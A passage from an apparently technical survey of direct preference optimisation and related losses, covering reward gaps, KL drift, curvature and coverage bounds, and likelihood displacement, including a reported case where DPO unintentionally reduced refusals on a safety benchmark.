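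If all rejected responses come from one small model, the new average direction reflects that model's habits as well as quality. These habits might include repetition, short answers or a particular way of formatting lists. DPO can lower its loss by moving away from them, even where they are unrelated to errors. Model size is also an indirect label for quality. On an easy prompt, the small model may answer as well as the large one, but the dataset will still mark its response as rejected.

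### Separating the gap from its companions

The experiments differ in what they hold constant as the gap or its weight changes.

| Comparison | Number of pairs | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, three gap levels | equal | different | probably less accurate at small gaps |
| Pang and colleagues, equal ratings | equal | high-rated or low-rated | no difference in rating behind them |
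| Rho, amplification on or off | equal | the same | contradicting ones lose weight |
| Luo and colleagues, flipped labels | equal | the same | 10% to 30% flipped |
| Tsai and colleagues, required lead | 148,764 to 1,815 | different | probably more accurate at large leads |

Only the three-way split by Pang and colleagues varies the gap while keeping the number of pairs fixed, and it supports the view that pairs with large gaps are more useful to DPO. The equal-rating pairs and the delta-learning result separate the effect of the gap from that of absolute quality, and both suggest that the gap matters more. The sweep by Tsai and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, but it shows that a few thousand well-chosen pairs can improve a model considerably.

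None of these studies separates the effect of the gap from the effect of label noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels get noisier as the gap shrinks, because the worse response wins more single comparisons. Separating the two effects would take many labels per pair. If the majority vote of several hundred annotators set each label, even small-gap pairs would mostly have correct labels, and DPO could train on equal numbers of small-gap and large-gap pairs with similar label accuracy. If the small-gap pairs still gave worse results, the cause would have to be the responses themselves.

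## Tails, curvature and coverage: what limits movement from the reference policy

RLHF penalises the KL divergence from the reference policy throughout training. DPO, IPO and the other margin-based losses have no such term. The shape of $f$ helps keep the policy near the reference, but it acts only through the responses in the dataset.

### The loss near the starting point

At the start of training every scaled margin is close to 0, so the first terms of a Taylor series describe the loss well. Tang and colleagues expand it to second order:

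$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)] \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \frac{f''(0)\,\beta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2].$$

The slope $f'(0)$ is negative, so lowering the first-order term raises the average margin. The second-order term penalises the squared margin and is smallest when the policy hasn't moved from the reference.

Completing the square turns the expansion into a multiple of $(\beta'\rho-1)^2$ plus a constant, with

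$$\beta' = \left|\frac{f''(0)}{f'(0)}\right|\beta.$$

This is the IPO loss with a different coefficient. The ratio $f''(0)/|f'(0)|$ is 1 for the squared loss, where $f'(0)=-2$ and $f''(0)=2$, and $\frac12$ for the logistic loss, where $f'(0)=-\frac12$ and $f''(0)=\frac14$. DPO at $\beta=0.1$ therefore starts out like IPO at $\beta=0.05$, as if it had a target margin of 20.

The resemblance holds until $u$ is about 1. The expansion approximates DPO's pair weight as $\frac12-\frac u4$, which is 0.25 at $u=1$, close to the true weight of 0.27. At $u=2$ the expansion gives 0, but the true weight is 0.12.

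The ratio is also 1 for the exponential and truncated quadratic losses and $\frac12$ for the Savage loss. For the hinge loss it is 0, because the hinge is a straight line around $u=0$. The hinge's only restraint on movement is the corner at $u=1$, which a Taylor series around 0 doesn't capture.

### Pushes that fade, stop or reverse

Further from the start, the effect of the loss depends on its tail, meaning its shape at large $u$. The push to increase $u$ fades under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, stops under the hinge and truncated quadratic losses, and reverses under the squared loss.

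A fading gradient, which Tang and colleagues count as a form of regularisation, slows the policy down but doesn't give it an endpoint. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses this movement when the margins are approximately linear in the weight change. DPO is then a logistic regression whose features are the gradients of the margins. If some weight change ranks every pair correctly, the direction of the weight change converges to the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length, while the length keeps growing. The pairs with the smallest margins determine this direction, because a pair at $u=5$ has about 150 times the gradient weight of a pair at $u=10$.

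DPO's push fades slowly enough to drive rejected responses to extremely low probabilities. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. When only two responses exist, the rejected response's probability $q$ falls at a rate of $2\eta q^2(1-q)$ under fine-tuning and $2\eta\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,q(1-q)$ under DPO. With $\beta=0.1$, equal learning rates and a reference policy that gives each response 50%, integrating the two rates shows that fine-tuning gets $q$ down to 10% almost five times as fast as DPO, but DPO reaches one in a million about 2,300 times as fast as fine-tuning.

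Tang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the reference policy when they trained small T5 models to write summaries. At large $\beta$, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept it lowest, the hinge loss came next, and the three losses with fading weights allowed the most. The tails predict this order better than the ratio at $u=0$, which would wrongly rank the exponential loss level with the squared loss and put the hinge loss last. This makes sense at large $\beta$, where a small change in $\rho$ is enough to move $u into the tail. At small $\beta$, the losses hardly differed.

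*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) argues that the risk of preference training damaging a model's stored knowledge comes from training far past the optimum, not from the loss's shape. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ scores at least as well as the reference policy on the KL-penalised objective, so its KL divergence from the reference can't exceed its reward gain divided by $\beta$. In the earlier three-response example, $\pi^*$ gains 0.65 in reward at $\beta=1$ and has a KL divergence of 0.32.

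The argument works when the loss has a finite optimum that training can overshoot. When each pair has one label and the policy can fit every label, DPO has no such optimum, so the shape of the loss determines whether one exists.

### A penalty on the dataset's responses

The second-order term and the KL penalty are both zero when $\pi=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the term looks like a substitute for the penalty, but they average over different responses.

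Let $a(y)=\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$, so that $\rho=a(y)-a(y')$. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from the dataset's source $\mu$, then $\frac12\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$ is the variance of $a(y)$ under $\mu$. The gradient of the KL divergence has a similar form:

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[a(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\tfrac12\rho^2\big].$$

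The second equality comes from multiplying out $\rho\nabla\rho$. The cross-terms vanish because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero under $\pi$, which leaves two equal terms. (Tang and colleagues' version is missing the outer factor of $\frac12$, which doesn't affect their argument.) The KL penalty therefore also pulls squared margins towards zero, but for responses that the policy generates, whereas the offline penalty does this only for responses in the dataset.

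The difference matters in the earlier example where annotators compare only the first and third of three responses. The optimal policy and a policy that gives the second response 90% probability have the same offline penalty, but their KL divergences are 0.32 and 0.84 respectively.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* states that any minimiser of the DPO loss is still a minimiser after the probabilities of all the dataset's responses to a prompt are scaled down by the same factor. The freed probability can go to any other responses. The loss is therefore flat in all of these directions.

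According to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), an offline-trained policy can have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy when the data covers only some responses. This happens only if the trained policy can produce a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. A language model gives every token some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but it can still be very large. For example, if the reference policy gives each token of a nonsensical 300-token string a probability of $10^{-5}$, a policy that always produces that string has a KL divergence of about 3,450. The paper's remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples. Generating these samples takes some of the compute that offline training would otherwise save.

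Tang and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a toy example in which a "response" is a single number. The reference policy is a mixture of three bell curves centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the trained policy is the same mixture shifted by an amount $c$. The data come from another mixture of three narrower curves with randomly chosen centres. Both penalties are zero at $c=0$, but the offline penalty also has several local minima, some of them far from 0. Gradient descent on the offline penalty could therefore settle far from 0 and leave the KL divergence high. The researchers searched for such a case and found one within five random attempts. Real training starts at the equivalent of $c=0$, where the two penalties match most closely.

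They then tracked the offline penalty and the KL divergence while training a 700-million-parameter T5 model on human preferences between summaries, mainly with the squared loss. With a large $\beta$, the offline penalty stayed low, and the KL divergence increased as the penalty did. With a small $\beta$, the offline penalty grew quickly and was much less closely related to the KL divergence. The logistic loss produced slightly more variation in the KL divergence than most of the other losses.

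Where the offline penalty and the KL divergence moved together, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. Both spanned a factor of 100, with the KL divergence about ten times as large throughout, although Tang and colleagues conclude that it varies more drastically. If the policy's samples resembled the dataset, the KL divergence should be only half the offline penalty for small changes. At the low end, the variance of the log-ratios therefore seems to have been roughly twenty times as large on the policy's own summaries as on the dataset's. Keeping the margins small on the dataset did limit the KL divergence, but at a much higher level than one would expect from the offline penalty.

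### A bound with curvature and coverage

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, ask how far a trained policy can be from the one it should have learned. Their benchmark, $\pi^*$, is the policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair separately. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, this is the KL-penalised optimum from before. The bound rests on five assumptions:

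- Every policy in the class, and the reference policy, has log-probabilities between $-R/4$ and 0. All margins then lie between $-R$ and $R$.
- The policy class contains $\pi^*$.
- The loss is proper, which means that its best margin on a pair is a fixed function of the win probability $p$. The logistic and squared losses both meet this condition.
- The dataset covers $\pi^*$. The mean squared error in the policy's log-probabilities, after centring them for each prompt, is at most $C$ times as large on responses from $\pi^*$ as on the dataset.
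- The expected loss is curved around its minimum. It rises by at least $\frac c2$ times the mean squared error in the margin.

If the policy's expected loss exceeds the minimum by $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}.$$

(The lemmas in the proof actually give $\sqrt{2C\varepsilon/c}$ for the first term, so it depends on coverage too.)

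The ratio $\varepsilon/c$ converts an excess loss into an error in the margins on the dataset. A flat loss has a small $c$, so a policy can have nearly the minimum loss and still have large errors in its margins. Multiplying by $C$ converts the error on the dataset into an error on the responses that $\pi^*$ would produce. $C$ plays the same role as the coverage coefficient in REBEL's regret bound. In the three-response example with only one comparison, $C$ is infinite, because $\pi^*$ assigns 29% probability to a response for which errors can't be detected from the dataset.

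The next table gives the second derivative $f''(u)$ for four losses. In units of $\rho$, each value would be multiplied by $\beta^2$.

| Loss | $f''(u)$ | $u=0$ | $u=2$ | $u=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$ | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.0066 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | 1 | 0.135 | 0.0067 |
| Truncated quadratic | 2 if $u<1$, else 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The logistic loss has 38 times less curvature at $u=5$ than at $u=0$, while the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. Since the constant $c$ has to hold over the whole range of margins, it shrinks exponentially for DPO as the margins grow.

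Adding a quadratic penalty on the weights can restore curvature. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* points out that the penalty gives the loss a minimum curvature everywhere but also biases the solution, so the total error may not improve.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the constants for a 770-million-parameter T5 model that they trained on summaries of Reddit posts, using $\beta=0.1$ for the logistic loss and $\beta=0.5$ for the squared loss. By the end of training, the average margin was 73 under DPO and 4.7 under IPO. The curvature at those margins, in units of $u$, was 0.00066 for DPO and 2 for IPO. Dropping the reference policy changed these figures very little.

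The difference in $\beta$ explains only part of this contrast. By the Taylor argument, DPO at $\beta=0.1$ starts out like IPO at 0.05, and the IPO run used a coefficient ten times as large as that. But IPO at 0.05 would settle at a margin of 20, far below 73.

### How strong is the case for the squared loss?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the squared loss is ideal with respect to the bound. The bound can be used to identify relevant quantities, but it is too loose to guarantee much about a particular run on a real model. With $R=73$, the factor $e^R$ is about $10^{32}$. The assumption on log-probabilities requires an even larger $R$. For a 300-token response with a log-probability of −153, $R$ must be at least 612, which makes $e^R$ about $10^{266}$ for every loss.

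The values of $c$ also aren't comparable on their own, because $\varepsilon$ is in each loss's own units. Multiplying the logistic loss by 8 raises its curvature at $u=0$ to 2, the same as the squared loss, but it also multiplies $\varepsilon$ by 8, so $\varepsilon/c$ stays the same. Rescaling can't remove the 38-fold drop in the logistic loss's curvature between $u=0$ and $u=5$, but that drop partly reflects a difference in what the two losses estimate.

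Suppose $n$ annotators compare two responses with a true reward gap of 5, so that the better one wins with probability $p = 0.993$. The standard error of the best scaled margin is about $12/\sqrt n$ for the logistic loss and $0.16/\sqrt n$ for the squared loss. The squared loss estimates $2p-1$, which changes by only 0.013 per unit of reward gap at this point, so its standard error in units of reward gap is also about $12/\sqrt n$. The squared loss therefore provides no extra information about the reward gap. It keeps the margin stable by compressing large gaps, which may still be useful when the policy must not drift.

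A flat loss can also be harmless if we only need the order of the responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a pair's excess logistic loss is the Bernoulli KL from RPO, with the true win probability as the target. As in RPO, overshooting a large gap adds little to the excess loss.

From this they bound the policy's accuracy, meaning how often it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. An excess logistic loss of $\varepsilon$ lowers this accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ from the best achievable value. An excess of 0.005 therefore lowers it by at most 10 percentage points, however large the margins are. The bound contains no curvature constant, so DPO's weak curvature is a problem for the size of the margins, and hence for the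 distance from the reference policy, but much less for their sign.

The squared loss also needs a less realistic preference model. For one policy to minimise it on every pair, win probabilities have to be linear in the reward gap:

$$p = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\Delta r.$$

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Under the linear model, each gap is 0.6, so the gap between A and C is 1.2 and A should beat C 110% of the time, which is impossible. The Bradley-Terry model gives 94%. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model is less realistic. Where the linear model fails, $\pi^*$ doesn't exist and their theorem doesn't apply to IPO.

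Bradley-Terry can also fail when the order is consistent. If A beats C only 80% of the time in this example, no set of rewards reproduces all three win rates. Wills and colleagues measure this failure by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of responses, which gives zero under Bradley-Terry and 1.39 here. By their theorem, the unavoidable excess loss is at most 0.018 when the three responses are equally common. A larger model can't reduce this loss, because it comes from the preferences themselves.

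### Coverage limits every offline loss

Changing the loss can improve curvature, but it can't add comparisons that the data lacks. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO needs global coverage to reach the optimal policy, meaning the data must cover every response the policy might come to favour. Agarwal and colleagues require coverage only of $\pi^*$, but they also bound all log-probabilities, which introduces a factor of $e^R$.

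*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) weakens the coverage requirement by replacing the KL penalty with one based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which averages the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ instead of its logarithm. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 1,000 to this average, compared with 6.9 under the KL divergence, so the new penalty is much larger for large departures. The resulting guarantee needs the data to cover only the policy we compare the result with.

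Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a limit on how fast a policy trained with any offline loss, including DPO and IPO, can approach the target policy. They consider policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, up to normalisation, with $n$ labelled pairs sampled from the reference policy. In the worst case, the KL divergence from the target policy to the learned one can't shrink faster than $C/n$. The coefficient $C$ can grow as fast as $e^D$, where $D$ is the distance between the weights of the reference and target policies.

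Sampling from the current policy improves coverage, because once the policy has moved a little towards the target, its samples cover the target better and the next batch of labels is more informative. For online DPO, Kim and colleagues show that the error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, down to a floor set by the batch size. Their result requires batches large enough for the first round to make progress and a labeller that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

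With $C=1{,}000$, $D=6.9$ and a target error of 0.1 in the weights, offline DPO needs roughly 100,000 labels and online DPO roughly 5,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the batch size.

In the same analysis, the flatness of the logistic loss multiplies the number of labels that online DPO needs by $e^{4\beta D}$ when $\beta D$ isn't small. At $\beta=0.1$ and $D=6.9$, this factor is about 16, far below the coverage coefficient of 1,000. Both are worst-case figures, but they suggest that missing responses can be a bigger obstacle than the shape of the loss.

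Kim and colleagues also show that a well-chosen fixed set of responses can help. Their hybrid method takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution designed in advance to make all predictions about equally precise. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on $C$. Computing this distribution requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt, which seems impractical for a language model.

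Reward distillation also reduces the amount of data needed, because it learns from reward gaps instead of noisy labels. In the linear setting, regression on exact gaps recovers the target policy exactly from a finite number of pairs, provided that the differences between paired responses together span every direction the features allow.

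## Why the chosen response can lose probability: gradients of similar responses

A preference pair gives an offline loss no information about how much total probability the two responses should have. The margin depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so training can widen the margin and still lower the chosen response's probability, an effect called likelihood displacement.

Suppose a policy starts with a probability of 0.30 for the chosen response, 0.30 for the rejected one and 0.40 for all others combined. The table shows two policies that training could reach.

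| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Chosen response loses | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 2.3 |
| Chosen response gains | 0.545 | 0.055 | 0.40 | 2.3 |

Both trained policies make the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one. At $\beta=1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10 for both, and any other loss that depends only on the margin also has the same value for both. The way the model's weights connect the responses determines which policy training reaches.

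### One logit per response

Imagine a policy with a separate adjustable logit for every response, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The softmax's normalising sum cancels from the margin, so a gradient step on one pair adds some amount $c$ to the chosen logit, subtracts $c$ from the rejected one and leaves the rest alone. The chosen response's new probability is

$$\pi'_w = \frac{\pi_w e^{c}}{\pi_w e^{c} + \pi_l e^{-c} + \pi_o},$$

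where $\pi_o$ is the probability of all other responses. The denominator is a weighted average of $e^c$, $e^{-c}$ and 1, so it is smaller than $e^c$, and the chosen response gains probability at any step size. In the example, reaching a margin of 2.3 this way gives probabilities of about (0.66, 0.07, 0.28).

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports a similar result for a real language model after one step on a single pair. The chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost it. Unrelated responses barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained, a difference that wouldn't arise if each response had its own independent logit. After one step on a batch of pairs, many chosen responses lost probability.

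### Shared weights

In a language model, the same weights produce every response. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to those weights. In the common gradient form, a step on one pair moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step of size $s$, the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx s\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx s\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

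Their difference is $s\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin can't fall to first order. The chosen response loses probability when

$$g_w\cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2.$$

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition. It holds exactly when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds the length of $g_w$ divided by the length of $g_l$. The gradients must therefore point in similar directions, and the rejected response's gradient must be longer. The table shows the changes for $s=1$.

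| Length of $g_w$ | Length of $g_l$ | Cosine | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | +0.64 | −1.08 | +1.72 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.08 | −0.36 | +0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.36 | +0.08 | +0.28 |

In the last row both responses gain, so similarity alone doesn't determine the direction.

One shared weight is enough to produce the displaced policy from the first example. Suppose that raising the weight by 1 adds 1 to the chosen logit, nothing to the rejected logit and 1.82 to the logit of every other response. DPO raises the weight because this widens the margin. After the weight rises by 2.3, the probabilities are (0.10, 0.01, 0.89).

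Jian and colleagues also claim that the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities always increases. This is true of their log-probabilities, but the difference between the probabilities can shrink. If the chosen and rejected responses in the table's second row have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, a small step lowers the chosen response's probability by $0.048s$ and the rejected one's by $0.036s$.

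During DPO training of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly at first and then fell. The quantity $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$ also changed from positive to negative, while the rejected response lost probability throughout. A likely reason is that unlikely tokens have longer gradients. The squared length of the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is close to 0 when the token has a probability of 0.99 and at least 0.81 when it has a probability of 0.1. As DPO makes the rejected tokens less likely, $g_l$ grows, which makes it easier for $g_w\cdot g_l$ to exceed $\|g_w\|^2$.

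Every pair in a batch can affect the chosen response's log-probability, which changes by the sum of the inner products between $g_w$ and each pair's update. A response that gains from its own pair can therefore lose overall. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) credit Yuan and colleagues (2024) with the term "gradient entanglement" for the coupling between chosen and rejected updates, which can harm likelihoods even as preference accuracy improves.

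### Why similar pairs meet the condition

The most detailed account of which pairs cause displacement comes from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They start with responses of a single token. A language model turns the prompt into a vector $h$, the hidden state, and the logit of each token $z$ is the inner product of $h$ with that token's unembedding vector $W_z$. If training can adjust $h$ and all the unembeddings freely, the chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

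$$(W_w - \bar W)\cdot(W_w - W_l) \;+\; \|h\|^2\,(1-\pi_w+\pi_l),$$

where $\bar W$ is the average unembedding, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The second term comes from adjusting the unembeddings and is positive, as with separate logits. The first comes from moving the hidden state, which affects every token at once. It can be negative if the chosen and rejected unembeddings are similar or if likely tokens lie in the direction $W_w - W_l$.

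Training can move probability to a response with the opposite meaning. In a made-up example, one direction in the hidden state represents agreement, and the unembeddings along it are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is the chosen token and "Never" the rejected one, $W_w - W_l$ is +1, so training moves the hidden state towards agreement, which favours "Yes".

| Movement of the hidden state | No | Never | Yes |
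|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 |

"No" does become more likely relative to "Never", but "Yes" gains more than either.

Razin and colleagues observed the same pattern in three language models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with it in one token. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The next table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

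| Model | Chosen, rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

In the third row, most of the lost probability could have gone to the same answer with different capitalisation or a leading space. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to substantially worse responses, as with "Yes" in the first row. Neither the logistic loss nor the supervised round is necessary for displacement, since results were similar with IPO and with models that skipped that round.

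For longer responses, the similarity of hidden states also matters. Two tokens predicted from similar hidden states use the unembedding weights in similar ways, so lowering one token's probability can affect the other. Razin and colleagues simplify the resulting expression into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement, and computing it takes one forward pass over the dataset.

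To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of its range. On UltraFeedback, sets with higher scores always led to larger drops in the chosen log-probability, while sets with the lowest scores raised it. Neither the edit distance between the texts nor the inner product of the last hidden states predicted displacement. An ordinary embedding model may also measure the wrong kind of similarity, which could help explain why Pang and colleagues found no greater similarity in small-gap pairs when they used one.

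CHES also depends on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of inner products between hidden states from different responses were positive. If every hidden state were the same vector of length 1, the score would be $n_w(n_l-n_w)$ for chosen and rejected responses of $n_w$ and $n_l$ tokens. A 300-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected one would score −30,000, and swapping them would give +20,000. A high score can therefore reflect a longer rejected response as well as similar content.

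### Preference training that reduced refusals

Displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues tried to make two instruction-tuned models refuse more unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between responses of the same type.

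| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another and moved probability towards compliance. Choosing at random between responses of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's choices weren't the cause.

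Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced refusals, even though every chosen response was a refusal. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also reduced refusals, but that drop is less surprising because the chosen responses were non-refusals. The first result is the stronger evidence for displacement.

### Why likely outputs gain

The gradient condition determines when the chosen response loses probability, but not which responses gain it. To first order, the log-probability of any response $z$ changes by $s\,g_z\cdot(g_w-g_l)$, so it rises most for responses whose gradients have the largest inner product with $g_w-g_l$.

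Ren and Sutherland use the term "squeezing effect" for the tendency of probability to concentrate on outputs that are already likely. Mouiche and Bahi explain that the effect comes from the softmax and also appears in ordinary multiclass logistic regression. Lowering the log-probability of one class by gradient descent raises the logit of each other class in proportion to its own current probability. The table shows one such step, with a step size of 1, on a distribution over four tokens.

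| | Most likely token | Second | Third | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

The second and third tokens lose probability although the update targets neither of them.

In the earlier result for separate logits, a step on a pair left all other logits unchanged because the chosen response's update cancelled the rise in them. Squeezing can still occur in longer responses because this cancellation stops after the first token that differs. From then on, the two responses have different contexts, and the model receives a purely negative update at each position in the rejected response. If each context had its own logits, squeezing would affect only the rejected response's contexts, but shared weights can spread it to the chosen response's contexts.

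Jian and colleagues claim more generally that if the chosen response loses probability, the most likely response must gain it. They asked a small Qwen model for $11\times12$ and built pairs from its correct and incorrect answers, leaving out its most likely output. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but it also made the omitted output more likely.

The claim isn't true in general, although the experiment is consistent with it. Suppose a single weight multiplies scores of 1 for the chosen response, 0 for the rejected one, 0 for the most likely response and 10 for a fourth, and their probabilities are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The average score, weighted by probability, is 2.2, so raising the weight lowers the probabilities of the first three responses and raises only that of the fourth, even though the fourth began with half the probability of the most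 likely one.

### What changing the loss can do

Changing the classification loss $f$ changes only the pair weight. As long as that weight is positive, its size doesn't affect whether the chosen response gains or loses probability on that step. A loss whose gradient vanishes or reverses at a target margin can still limit how far the displacement goes.

The limit can have a large effect. Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. DPO reached an average margin of 14.5 and lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 11.9, which divides its probability by about 150,000. IPO reached a margin of 8.5 and lowered the log-probability by only 0.95.

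Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, change what goes into the loss instead. They replace the difference between the implicit rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$ with

$$\min(r_w,\,-\alpha r_l), \qquad 0<\alpha\le 1.$$

Lowering $r_l$ further can no longer compensate for a fall in $r_w$. Each step updates whichever response sets the minimum. An update to the rejected response can still lower the probability of a similar chosen response, but the chosen response then sets the minimum and receives the next update.

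They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model with the six losses of Tang and colleagues. The new margin raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks under every loss, by 0.4 to 5.0 percentage points. With the ordinary margin, replacing DPO's logistic loss with another convex loss raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points. The smallest gains are weak evidence of improvement, because one benchmark has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.67 points.

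In the main comparison, the best version of the method scored 46.7% and DPO scored 41.0%, a difference of 5.7 points. The paper's abstract gives the gain over DPO as 11.7 points, but that is the gain over the untrained model, which scored 35.0%.

### Giving the chosen response more weight

Several remedies change the balance between the two gradients. If a method moves the weights along $a\,g_w - b\,g_l$ with positive $a$ and $b$, the chosen response loses probability when

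$$\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2} > \frac{a}{b}.$$

For DPO, $a/b=1$. The left side is 1.08 for the displaced pair in the earlier table, so a small increase in $a/b$ would reverse the fall. The next table gives $a/b$ for the main remedies, where $t$ is the rejected response's current probability divided by its reference probability.

| Method | Ratio $a/b$ |
|---|---|
| DPO, IPO and other functions of the margin | 1 |
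| DPO plus a supervised term with coefficient $\alpha$ | $1+\alpha/[\beta\sigma(-u)]$ |
| DPOP, when the chosen response is below its reference probability | $1+\lambda$ |
| BDPO, with mixing weight $m$ | $1+(1-m)/(mt)$ |
| Gate-DPO, with gate $g$ | $1/g$ |

**A supervised term** adds $-\alpha\log\pi(y_w)$ to the DPO loss, as CPO does. At $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and $u=0$, the chosen response's gradient gets 21 times the weight of the rejected response's. This ratio grows as the DPO weight shrinks, so supervised learning increasingly dominates. MixDPO uses only the supervised update for its smallest-gap pairs.

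Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback to make the dynamics easy to see. DPO lowered the probability of both responses. Adding the supervised term pushed the chosen response's probability towards 100% and moved the policy far from the reference. The test was extreme, but it shows the drawback of a term that doesn't fade once the preference has been learned.

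Jian and colleagues combine DPO with a supervised objective on a different set of weights. They also penalise cases where $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$, which are the only cases where the chosen response can lose probability to first order. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 35.4% after adding ordinary DPO and 49.3% with the combined method. The method needs extra supervised steps within each update and the gradient of a gradient's length.

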